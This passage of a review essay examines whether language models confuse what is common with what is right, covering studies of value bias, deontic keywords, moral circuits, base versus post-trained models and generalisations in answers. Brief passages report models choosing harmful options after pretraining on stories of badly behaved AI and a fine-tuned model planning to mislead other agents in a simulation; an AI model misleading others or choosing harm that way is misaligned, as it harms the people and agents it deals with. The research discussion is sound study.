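The problem of lopsided quantities also remains in the longer list. Some items are hardly questions of fact. "Amount of emergency savings recommended for a person" is a request for advice, and "number of steps to take in a day" is close to one.

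The researchers also compared the original 36 quantities with the human data and found no correlation between the size of the bias in GPT-4 and in people (−0.02). They conclude that the model's ideals differ from ours. This is plainly true in some cases. People put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at about 14%, while GPT-4's answer was 0. But the comparison uses the old answers, including 3.7 calories, and there would also be no correlation if those answers had little to do with the questions.

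### Good teachers and early discharges

A further experiment used descriptions instead of numbers of hours or calories. The researchers gave GPT-4 Bear and Knobe's descriptions, six for each of eight concepts such as grandmothers, salads and hospitals. The model rated on a scale from 0 to 7 how average each one was, how ideal it was, and how good an example of its kind it was. One described a 25-year-old high-school teacher who captivates her students and has raised their test scores single-handedly. GPT-4 gave her 1 for being average and 7 for being ideal. It gave her 6.7 as an example of a high-school teacher, compared with 3.8 for a competent but boring teacher whom it rated much more average.

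In 39 of the 46 cases where the average and ideal ratings differed, the rating as an example differed from the average in the direction of the ideal. That rating combined three questions, about "good", "paradigmatic" and "prototypical" examples, and the word "good" is itself evaluative. The word mattered for a hospital with a spa and mountain views, which got 5.5 as a good example but only 2.5 on the other two questions. The inspiring teacher, however, scored 6.5 even as a prototypical example.

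Sivaprasad and colleagues worry that such ratings penalise people who don't fit a traditional picture. In their example, a 55-year-old grandmother who goes to casinos and rock concerts scored only 4.5 as an example of a grandmother. But GPT-4 rated her 2.5 for being average and 5.5 for being ideal, so the ideal seems to have raised her score, while her low rating for being average brought it down.

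This experiment is the most closely related of the three to generics, because a model, like a person, might accept "teachers inspire their students" based on a good example of a teacher. Nobody has tested whether models judge generics this way.

In the last case, GPT-4 played a doctor and decided how many weeks to wait before discharging a patient with four symptoms. For abdominal pain, cramping, bloating and changed bowel habits, it estimated the average recovery at 3.7 weeks and the ideal at 2.2, and discharged the patient after 2.5. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its decision was on the ideal side of the average, which usually meant an earlier discharge. Some of the differences are trivial, such as 12 weeks against an average of 12.5. A doctor may also reasonably consider what would be best. But wanting a patient to recover quickly isn't evidence that the patient has recovered, and a hospital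 that used such a model to predict when beds would become free would get the wrong dates.

The researchers' web summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), advises developers to treat a model's answers as "opinions with a moral tilt, not neutral draws". The experiments support this advice when a question doesn't specify whether it is about what is usual or what is desirable, but not when it explicitly asks for an average. The models answered that kind of question correctly in the one case where the researchers knew the right answer.

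### Duties without the word "must"

*Deontological Keyword Bias* tests models on two kinds of sentences. Some describe a person's role and something it requires, such as "I am a laboratory testing technician. So I keep samples sealed until testing." Others describe everyday actions that involve no duty, such as putting protein powder in a daughter's shake. The researchers made a second version of each sentence with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked models which sentences were about obligation.

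On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o rated the duty sentences 4.95 with a word of obligation and 0.30 without one. People rated them 4.17 and 3.11. People recognized most of the duty without the word, presumably because they know what laboratory technicians are supposed to do, but GPT-4o appeared to detect almost none of it. When the everyday sentences contained a word of obligation, GPT-4o rated them 4.90 and people rated them 3.33.

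If models read this way, they would miss the norm in normative generics, where listeners rely most on their knowledge of social roles.

However, GPT-4o and the human participants answered different questions. People answered "Does the context of the sentence imply an obligation?" on a scale from 1 to 5, while the model had to answer 1 or 0 to whether the sentence "is deontic". Linguists use the technical term "deontic" mainly for words such as "must" and "may". A linguist could correctly say that "So I keep samples sealed until testing" isn't a deontic sentence, while knowing that technicians have a duty to do it. The model may therefore have given correct answers to a question about wording rather than obligation.

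The scores aren't comparable either. GPT-4o classified 6% of the unmarked duty sentences as deontic, and 6% of 5 is 0.30, so its score of 0.30 seems to be the share of yes-answers multiplied by 5, not an average of low ratings. The human score of 3.11 is slightly above the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5.

When the researchers asked instead whether the sentence "is an obligation", the effect of the words remained. This wording drops the technical term but is still about the sentence rather than the situation. When they asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models stopped finding obligations in the everyday sentences, with or without "must". So the answers depend considerably on how the model interprets the question.

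Results from other models also make an inability to recognise unmarked duties less likely. When the duty sentences contained no word of obligation, Llama-3.1-8B classified 98% of them as deontic and Gemma-9B 90%, while both classified at most 1% of the everyday sentences that way. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B classified only 6% of the unmarked duties as deontic. The larger model is more likely to have interpreted "deontic" more strictly than to have lost the ability to recognise a technician's duties. But the small models may have had an easier clue, because only the duty sentences came with a separate line about the speaker's role.

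In one test, GPT-4o classified 62% of everyday sentences with a word of obligation as deontic, but only 8% after it was shown one sentence that expressed a duty and one that only sounded like it. For six models together, the figure fell from 88% to 48% with one example of each kind, and to 28% with two of each and a request to reason. A model that can correct this error after two examples probably understood the difference already. All the sentences in this test contained a word of obligation, so it shows that examples make models less likely to see duties that aren't there, but not whether they would help GPT-4o recognize duties expressed without such a word.

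The words also mattered less when the question was practical. The researchers wrote 110 conflicts, for example about a volunteer who has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday and then has a family emergency. They asked the models whether the volunteer still had to go. Adding "must" to the promise made little difference to the answers and did not consistently make the models more likely to say that the duty still held. The strong reliance on keywords may therefore be largely due to the labelling task.

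### Comforting or mocking a crying child

Labels and scores can't show what a model responds to when it judges conduct. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked inside 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether the parts that produce a moral judgment respond to moral content, to good and bad conduct of any kind, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

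The experiment used pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. The pairs were about morality, prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, except for some in which nobody's conduct is judged. Five annotators who didn't know the experiment's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed. Each model then completed each phrase twice, once with "is morally" added to the end and once with just "is".

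To find the responsible parts, the researchers examined attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. They copied a head's output from the "comforting" prompt into the "mocking" prompt. If the answer became more favourable, that head carried some of the judgment. They had already identified ten such heads in each model using an earlier set of moral prompts.

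These heads were not specific to morality. With the word "morally" in the prompt, they carried the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for pairs about manners or prudence (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, so the heads still contributed when no moral word was present. In 400 scenarios from ETHICS, the collection that supplied the sentences about duties, removing the ten heads reduced the difference the model made between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, compared with 1–3% for ten heads chosen at random.

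Another method, using sparse autoencoders, gave a result much more like the keyword bias. Sparse autoencoders break a hidden state down into a small number of features, each of which ideally stands for something recognisable. The features that had seemed to be about morality responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the phrase described. The heads show that the models also evaluate what happens in the phrase, but a researcher who looked only at these features would have concluded that the models judge by keywords alone.

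That evaluation falls short of understanding a norm. "Mocking" is itself a disapproving word, so the models could do well just by detecting words for nasty behaviour. When the prompt left out "morally", the same heads were just as important for phrases in which something good or bad merely happens to someone. They seem to respond to whether things are going well or badly for a person, rather than to whether someone has broken a rule. Liga and colleagues didn't test statements like "Boys don't cry", which has neither a disapproving verb nor an obvious victim.

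### Whether both results can hold

In the experiments with numbers, ideals appear to influence models' answers even when nobody asked for ideals. Models also appear to miss norms that people recognize in the experiments with duties. These results could both be right, although it seems unlikely that a norm would influence a model that fails to identify it.

There is no conflict for glubbing, because the prompt stated its value explicitly and attached a grade to every number. These markers could have shifted the answers of a model that relied entirely on keywords. The best-controlled evidence that ideals affect answers therefore doesn't show whether unmarked norms affect them too.

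In the experiments on teachers and hospital patients, by contrast, the ideal came from the model's own training. But a model can be influenced by an ideal without being able to label a sentence as a norm. GPT-4 could treat an inspiring teacher as an exemplary teacher even if it couldn't classify "So I inspire my students" as deontic or not. Similarly, most of the people who rated the same descriptions for Bear and Knobe would have struggled to say how much of their rating reflected the average and how much the ideal.

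The results from inside the models fit this explanation. The models evaluate what a phrase describes whether or not a moral word is present, while some features respond mainly to the word. The wording could dominate the answer when the task is to give a label, while the evaluation has more room to influence an example or an estimate. This is still a conjecture, because the three groups of researchers used different materials and mostly different models, and nobody has given one model both kinds of task about the same norm.

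If the conjecture is right, a model could classify "nurses are patient" as a plain description and, when asked to portray a typical nurse, describe one who never loses her temper. Asking the model whether its portrait contained a norm wouldn't reliably reveal the problem, because the model would check for an explicit "should" and the portrait has none.

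## Comparing models before and after post-training

If a model describes the typical nurse as someone who never loses her temper, the description is false because it reflects how people would like nurses to be rather than how they are. The opposite error produces bad advice, such as that a new nurse ought to work unpaid overtime because most nurses do. A model could make either error without the other.

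The errors also seem to come from different stages of training. When a model turns a regularity into a rule, the likely cause is pretraining, which rewards a model for matching what people write. When a model makes people look better than they are, the likely cause is post-training, which rewards answers that people approve of. Researchers can check by comparing a post-trained model with the base model it came from. If the base model already makes the error, post-training can't be the only cause. If only the post-trained model makes it, post-training either created the error or brought out a tendency the base model had learned but didn't show.

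### Three statements about nurses

Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that the bias comes from pretraining. Developers judge a language model by how closely its probabilities match human text, and a model that matches it closely will almost certainly pick up some of what shaped that text, including people's prejudices. Resnik illustrates the problem with three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States today: nurses work in healthcare, most of them dress in blue on the job, and most would put on a dress for a formal event.

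Working in healthcare is part of what "nurse" means. Wearing blue isn't, but nobody minds if a person or a program uses it to guess who is a nurse. But a party guest who met a woman in a dress and a man in a suit would be behaving badly if he assumed that she was more likely to be a nurse, even if statistics supported the assumption. Resnik argues that a program that only predicts text has no basis for telling these cases apart. "Nurse" turns up near "hospital" because of what the word means and near "she" because of how society divides up jobs, but both appear in text only as patterns of words.

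The argument also applies to generics. "Nurses work in hospitals" and "nurses put their patients first" have the same form, but only the second is likely to be a demand. Resnik's conclusion is different, though, from the claim that models mistake what is common for what is right. A model that uses dresses to guess who is a nurse needn't treat a nurse in trousers as doing anything wrong. A model that couldn't tell norms from regularities at all couldn't treat a regularity as a norm, because it would have no separate concept of a norm.

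Resnik doesn't expect post-training to solve the problem. The people who rate answers disagree with one another, and norms change (during the Great Depression, wearing glasses carried a stigma). Training also penalises the model for moving too far from the base model, which preserves harmful patterns along with useful ones. Resnik cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans in positive terms when asked, yet showed prejudice against people who wrote in African American English.

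### What a base model can already distinguish

Besides stating regularities and norms in the same form, text contains arguments about norms. Hardly anyone disputes that boys are children, but men write memoirs about being told that boys don't cry, and parents ask advice columns whether to say it. A model that has to predict what follows each sentence will do better if it represents which generalisations people dispute. The patterns of words therefore carry some information about the difference between regularities and norms, but whether a model learns it is an empirical question. Open dispute would help least with customs that nobody has questioned yet.

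Resnik concedes that the argument doesn't prove that pretrained models fail to encode the relevant distinctions. Resnik thinks asking a model wouldn't settle the matter, since its answers can obscure what it has learned. Evidence from inside base models is more useful. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reported that BERT, an early model that had learned only from text, contained a direction along which one can score actions as things to do or not to do.

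Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. For each of five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, they used short scenarios to find the direction inside each model that separates the concern from social convention. Then they tested whether the same direction picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern. It did so in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, although in the weakest cases it was only a little better than guessing. Post-training strengthened this existing separation for care in one Llama model and weakened it for all five concerns in one Qwen model.

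Liga and colleagues found something similar with a test that named the standard. They gave each of 14 models five examples, then had it complete sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". On 81–92% of the prompts, each model, whether base or post-trained, gave the human annotators' choice the highest probability among the words for five standards (morality, prudence, manners, taste and evidence). The attention heads that carried a moral judgment were also much the same before and after post-training. How the judgment was spread over all the heads in a base model correlated with how it was spread in the post-trained version at between 0.87 and 0.97.

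However, Liga and colleagues gave the post-trained models plain text, without the chat format that developers had trained them to expect. That may have made them behave more like base models than they would in a conversation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) warns about this kind of comparison, because the format alone can produce or remove a difference. Its results suggest that even a base model doesn't simply equate what happens with what is right. The base version of OLMo-3 chose wrong actions more readily than its judgments of those actions would predict, and the later stages of post-training did little to change this gap.

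These findings are good evidence that pretraining gives a model some grasp of norms, but they don't show whether base models distinguish habits from duties. Yu and colleagues separated moral concerns from conventions, which are also norms, and Liga and colleagues used phrases in two versions, one plainly better than the other. Neither study gave a model a neutral habit and varied how common it was.

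### Predicting what people do

The main evidence that post-training has an effect comes from games. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whether or not the product is good. The people were playing against language models, which most of the games presented under names like "Alice".

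The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, and recorded the probability it assigned to "accept" and "reject" as the next word. They then correlated these probabilities with what people had done. The model with the higher correlation in each pair won that comparison. The researchers left out pairs in which either model put too little probability on the permitted answers, or in which both predicted people's decisions badly.

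| Decisions | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. When people played these games for ten rounds, base models predicted their choices much better than post-trained models did. When people played only once, post-trained models predicted better, as they did when people chose between two lotteries. The same reversal happened within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, before there was any history, post-trained models won 61 comparisons and lost 32. From the second round onwards, they won 4 and lost 82.

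Base models are suited to plain text and post-trained models to chat, so the prompt format could have decided the result. In the main comparison, each model got its usual format. Shapira and colleagues also gave both models plain text, and base models won by 5.0 to 1. When both got the chat format, which the base models had not been trained on, base models won by 5.3 to 1. Both ratios are well below the 9.7 to 1 in the main comparison, so format may account for part of the gap, but it does not account for most of it. Rewording the prompt made little difference. Base models won 105 to 3 even when the prompt was an explicit request to predict what a human would do.

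Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias. The people who rate answers prefer cooperative and fair behaviour, so the model learns to expect such behaviour and then fails to predict players who bluff or retaliate. If that is right, post-trained models mistake what people should do for what people usually do. Post-training can't be the only cause of that error, because even base models gave answers that leaned towards the ideal in the value-bias experiments.

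However, "normative" here can mean either rational by the standards of game theory or fair and cooperative. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Game theorists call this the rational solution, but in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, that solution is for both players to betray each other, which raters would be unlikely to reward as fair or cooperative. The post-trained models may just have become better at textbook problems, and people's choices in one-shot games correlate with the textbook solutions (r = 0.62).

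Base models may also do better in repeated games simply because they are good at continuing a pattern in a transcript. For example, a player who has turned down four low offers will probably turn down a fifth. If post-training weakens this skill, post-trained models will do worse as soon as a game has a history, regardless of the norms they have learned. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

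### What approval does to a probability

Shapira and colleagues explain the bias with a formula for the ideal result of training a model on rewards while penalising it for moving away from the base model:

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, r(y) is the reward for that answer, and p(y) is its probability after training. The number β sets how strong the penalty is, so a small β lets the reward change more. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Some papers write β as a multiplier of the reward, so that a large β has this effect.)

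Suppose that people do a common act 70% of the time and an act they approve of more 30% of the time, and that the base model has learned these proportions. The approved act gets a reward of 1, the common act gets 0, and β is 0.5. The common act keeps its weight of 0.7, because exp(0) is 1. The weight of the approved act becomes 0.3 × exp(2), or about 2.22. Dividing both weights by their sum, 2.92, gives probabilities of about 0.24 for the common act and 0.76 for the approved one. The approved act is now about as probable as the common act was before post-training.

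The proportions from pretraining still affect the result of post-training, which is Resnik's point about the penalty. An answer that is nearly impossible under the base model stays nearly impossible unless its reward is enormous. The reward also depends on pretraining, because developers usually make a reward model, the program that predicts people's preferences, by further training a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preferences, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. In scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model rated variants of "love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored "freedom". A comparison before and after post-training therefore can't neatly separate the values a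 model got from text from those it got from people's approval.

The example also tacitly assumes that the preference for approved behaviour carries over from questions about what to do to predictions of what people will do. The formula can't explain the game results without this assumption, because a reward depends on the question as well as the answer. If someone asks what most people do, a careful rater should approve of the accurate answer, and the formula would then make the common act *more* probable. The assumption is plausible and would fit the results, but the formula doesn't imply it.

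Some kinds of post-training change a model less than in the example. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that a model acquires most of its values when it is trained to imitate example answers. Later training on preferences usually changes those values little, the paper found, because the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets express much the same values. In the formula, this means the reward advantage is close to zero. With an advantage of 0.1 instead of 1, the probability of the approved act in the example would rise only from 0.30 to 0.34. Training on preferences did change the model when the researchers built datasets in which the two answers expressed clearly different values.

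### Knowing that it is 70/30 and always saying the same thing

Post-training can also leave a model able to describe a distribution of answers but unable to sample from it, and this is easy to mistake for an ideal. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 runs. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. The prompt had already stated those figures, but the model also described real opinions more accurately than it simulated them. On 100 questions from American surveys, the researchers had the model answer as 100 different people and compared the spread of answers with the real one. They measured the mismatch as the share of answers that would have to change, from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The simulated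 people scored 0.46, while a single request for the distribution of opinions scored 0.22.

Base models match invented distributions better than post-trained models do, though still not well. Across five such distributions, the average mismatch rose from 0.19 in the base version of a Llama model to 0.34 in the post-trained version, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model. In OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the mismatch grew from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training to imitate example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A version of the Qwen model trained on trillions of additional tokens of ordinary text and code did as well as the base model, so more training in general doesn't cause the increase.

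This collapse need not favour approved answers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of cases, though nobody thinks people ought to choose that number. When one answer was meant to be more frequent than the others, the collapse favoured it. Collapse can therefore raise the probability of a common act from 0.7 to 1, whereas the reward formula can reduce it to 0.24. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models first amplify the dominant patterns in their data and that post-training then pulls them towards what developers consider desirable. The sampling results suggest that post-training can also amplify a dominant pattern that no one has decided is desirable.

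Collapse might also explain some of the base models' success in the games, because a model that is nearly certain of every answer is bad at predicting people whose choices vary. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using almost 26 million responses from psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Too much certainty alone should not have changed how often a model's most probable answer matched people's choices. The post-trained models' most probable answers matched less often, so something else had changed as well.

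The average effect was small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions), but it has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues found the effect in every domain they examined, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that post-training helped with lotteries and one-shot games. The results may differ partly because the two groups used different measures. Binz and colleagues scored the probability that a model gave to each person's response, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For the lotteries and one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues only checked whether a model's probabilities rose and fell with the proportion of people who made a choice.

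Further training can also make models more like people if people's behaviour is the target. Centaur, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments, predicted people's responses better than its base model did, even on new tasks. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training on human answers made a model's answers harder to distinguish from people's, whereas training on people's preferences could make them easier to distinguish. When post-training makes models less like people, the reason seems to be that developers usually train for good answers rather than typical ones.

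### An experiment with Hibbles

None of these comparisons used generics, and the games tested only whether models infer that something is common because it is right. To find out whether text teaches a model to treat something as right because it is common, researchers would have to control how common it is in the text. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) shows that this is feasible on a small scale. It describes tiny models trained on edited texts that differ in how often they support a particular rule, such as matching pronouns to gender.

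In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable experiment on conduct with much larger models. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with documents about how AI systems behave making up about 1% of the text. A model trained without these documents chose the harmful option in 45% of test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced this to 9%, and adding ones about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%. Much of the benefit of the good examples survived post-training. Descriptions of what AI systems do can therefore change what a model chooses to do. But the documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so the model may have learned from the reasons. It may also have been predicting how an AI assistant behaves, without judging that one should behave that way.

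Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, come closer to an experiment on generics. They trained copies of one model on four sets of documents about people who use chatbots. The sets described the same tasks and settings, but each gave the users a different main motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. Some passages were close to generics, describing researchers as a group using literature reviews to mislead funders. The model trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It also planned to mislead the other agents in a simulation where several agents shared a resource. It may have learned to treat exploiting people as acceptable, or only to expect that others would exploit it first. Kumar and colleagues can't separate these explanations because they didn't ask the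 models what users ought to do.

A direct test could borrow the Hibbles from the experiments on children. Researchers would write matched sets of documents in which either 90% or 10% of Hibbles eat red berries, worded either as "Hibbles eat red berries" or as "this Hibble eats red berries". The documents would contain no reasons, no praise or blame and no "should". After training a copy of the same base model on each set, the researchers would ask it how many Hibbles eat red berries and, separately, whether a Hibble who eats blue ones is doing anything wrong. Each copy's estimate of how many eat red berries should reflect the percentage in its documents. If disapproval of the blue-berry eater also rose with that percentage, the models would be treating what is common as what is right, and comparing the two wordings would show whether generics make this error worse. Giving every copy the same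 post-training and repeating the questions would show whether post-training increases or reduces the error. Another set, in which most Hibbles drop litter and others complain about it, would test whether reading objections to a common behavior makes a model less likely to treat it as right.

This design has a weakness if it starts from an existing base model, as Kumar and colleagues did. Such a model has already been trained on billions of sentences by people who think that things ought to express their natures. If its answers were critical of an atypical Hibble, the experiment would show that the model makes the inference, but the new documents would only have triggered it. To find out whether the habit comes from ordinary text, researchers would need to pretrain models from scratch on texts that differ in how often common behaviour is also approved behaviour. Tice and colleagues report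 that one of their runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. The models in *Natural Ungrokking* are hundreds of times smaller and need far less computing power to train, but they may be too small to give a meaningful answer about what a Hibble should do.

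## What models write about groups and what they advise

In most experiments on models so far, researchers chose the sentences, as with the stereotypes about liberals and invented craguils. In ordinary use, a model's answer to a question may contain generics that nobody asked for. A user who wants to know how to behave at a Korean wedding, or what salary to request, may act on them. Researchers have counted generics in such answers and compared the advice that models give to different people. They were mostly looking for stereotypes and unequal treatment, so their results bear on norms only indirectly.

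### How often models generalise about groups

The largest count comes from Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*. They collected 376,350 questions posted in 57 Reddit forums about seven countries, including India, Korea and the United States, and had three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B) answer all of them. The prompt asked the model to be a helpful assistant that answers the question directly, then gave the post and the name of the forum. It neither encouraged nor discouraged generalising.

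The researchers then used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to judge which of the roughly 1.1 million answers contained generalising language. The criteria were a label for a group, such as a nationality; a suitable grammatical form, such as a bare plural or an indefinite singular; and a claim that attributes a lasting characteristic to the whole group. The instructions were to ignore claims hedged with "some" or "many" but to count exaggerations with "always". An answer counted if it had at least one generalising sentence. The instructions covered only cultural groups (nationalities, ethnicities, regions and communities), so a sentence about boys or nurses would not normally have counted.

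By this measure, no model generalised in more than 15% of its answers. Ministral generalised most often and Llama least often in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic that the researchers compared. Generalising had little to do with whether an answer took an insider's or an outsider's point of view, although the researchers had suspected that models might rely on broad claims when writing about a culture as outsiders.

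Most of the judge's mistakes were "yes" labels on answers that contained no generalisation. Two people checked 150 of its decisions and accepted nearly all of its "no" labels, but only 71% of its "yes" labels. If it flags 15 answers out of 100, about 11 of them contain a generalisation, and it may have missed one or two others. This correction is rough because all the checked answers came from Llama.

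Whether this is a lot depends on how often people generalise. In *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024) trained a program to recognise generics about people and applied it to 1.07 million English tweets about political, ethnic or gender groups. The program found generics in 22.4% of the tweets (29.8% for ethnic groups, 21.2% for political groups and 18.2% for gender groups). Peters and Ojea Quintana had predicted that most of the tweets would contain generics, since philosophers and psychologists often call generics ubiquitous.

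It doesn't follow that models generalise less than people. The researchers found the tweets by searching for words like "women" and "Asians", so every tweet mentioned a group, whereas many of the Reddit posts came from forums about things like taxes or skincare. The tweet study also counted fragments, such as "Asian people: Smart as hell". On the other hand, a model's answer is usually much longer than a tweet, so it has more room for a generic. Pawar and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison, because every post in the Reddit collection had received at least one human comment, but they scored only the models' answers.

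In the study of tweets, about 74% of those with generics were negative, compared with 62% of those without. The audit of models didn't record whether a generalisation was flattering or hostile, so praise for Korean cooking and an insult about Korean drivers would have got the same label.

### Repeating a generalisation and reporting one

Unlike the audit, *GeniL* (Davani, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sentences that promote a generalisation from those that only mention one. For example, "As French they must be rude" promotes a generalisation, while "people think the French are very rude" mentions one. The paper uses about 50,000 sentences in nine languages from web pages, each containing the name of a group and a trait that people stereotypically associate with it. Annotators decided whether each sentence made a generalisation and, if so, whether it promoted or only mentioned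 it.

On average, only 5.9% of the sentences contained a generalisation, ranging from 1.9% in Hindi to 8.7% in Bengali. The sentence "My French friends think I am rude" contains both "French" and "rude" but makes no claim about the French. A researcher who only counts how often the two words occur together will therefore greatly overestimate how often a text expresses the stereotype.

Among the sentences that generalised, mere mentions made up about a fifth in English and about half in Malay. This matters for the audit because its judge looked for generalisations anywhere in an answer and had no separate label for those the answer rejects. An answer that mentions the idea that Russians are cold in order to correct it could count the same as one that repeats it.

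Promoting a generalisation is different from expressing a norm. Davani and colleagues give "The Swedes know how to stay warm and stylish in cold weather" as an example of promotion, but someone who says this is not telling Swedes how to dress. A coach who says "boys don't cry" to an injured child is endorsing a rule. Annotators who followed the GeniL instructions would presumably label both sentences as promotion. Limiting a search for normative generics to promoted generalisations would therefore exclude reports of what other people think, but it would not separate descriptions from rules.

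### How to answer a stereotype

When a user's message contains a stereotype, the model needs a way to respond. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (Allaway, Taneja and colleagues, 2023) compares five kinds of reply that a program can put together automatically. In response to "Scots are drunkards", the program could list kinds of Scots who aren't drunkards, such as babies, or name individuals, such as the actor Ewan McGregor. It could also extend the claim to another group ("Americans can also be drunkards") or to people in general ("lots of people can be drunkards"). Or it could ignore the content and say that all groups of people deserve tolerance.

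The researchers took 227 posts that implied a stereotype and asked crowdworkers to choose the best reply to each, as a content moderator would. The workers preferred replies saying that lots of people have the stereotyped trait. Replies that named exceptions to the stereotype were the least popular. GPT-3 supplied the exceptions, and some were absurd, such as Michael Jackson and Ryan Reynolds as examples of Ethiopians. But exceptions remained unpopular when the researchers left out replies that workers had marked as incorrect.

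This may be because generics survive exceptions, and people tend to treat someone who doesn't fit a stereotype as a special case. The reply about lots of people instead challenges the suggestion that drunkenness is distinctive of Scots. In Ryu and colleagues' equation, exceptions lower prevalence, while the broader reply lowers cue validity. If somebody puts prevalence at 10 and cue validity at 2, the equation gives an acceptability of 0.71. If a list of sober Scots persuades this person to halve the prevalence, acceptability falls only to 0.61. If the broader reply lowers cue validity to 0, acceptability falls to −1.41, and the person should reject the generic.

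These numbers are invented. Allaway and colleagues measured which reply people would choose to post, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The broader reply also works badly against a norm. Telling a crying boy that lots of people don't cry doesn't comfort him, and "girls don't cry either" extends the rule to girls. Someone who objects to the norm in "boys don't cry" has to object to the rule itself. Of the five replies, only the one about tolerance comes close to doing that.

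A model could also answer with a favourable generic, such as "Scots are hard-working". But like the counter-stereotypical generics that children hear, it might still present Scots as a natural kind. "Lots of people can be drunkards" avoids this problem because it doesn't describe Scots.

### What happens to a finding in a summary

Research summaries are useful for studying how models produce generics, because comparing a summary with the original text shows what the model changed. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. They looked for summaries that turned results about particular people into generics, past-tense results into present-tense ones, or descriptions into recommendations.

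One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also gave the doses, described the participants' other treatment and reported no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in youths with the disease.

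Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 stated their conclusions in a limited form. The table shows how many of these 80 the newer models broadened, first when the prompt only asked for a summary and then when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
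| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model that got the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether this resembles what happens when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test the idea. Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

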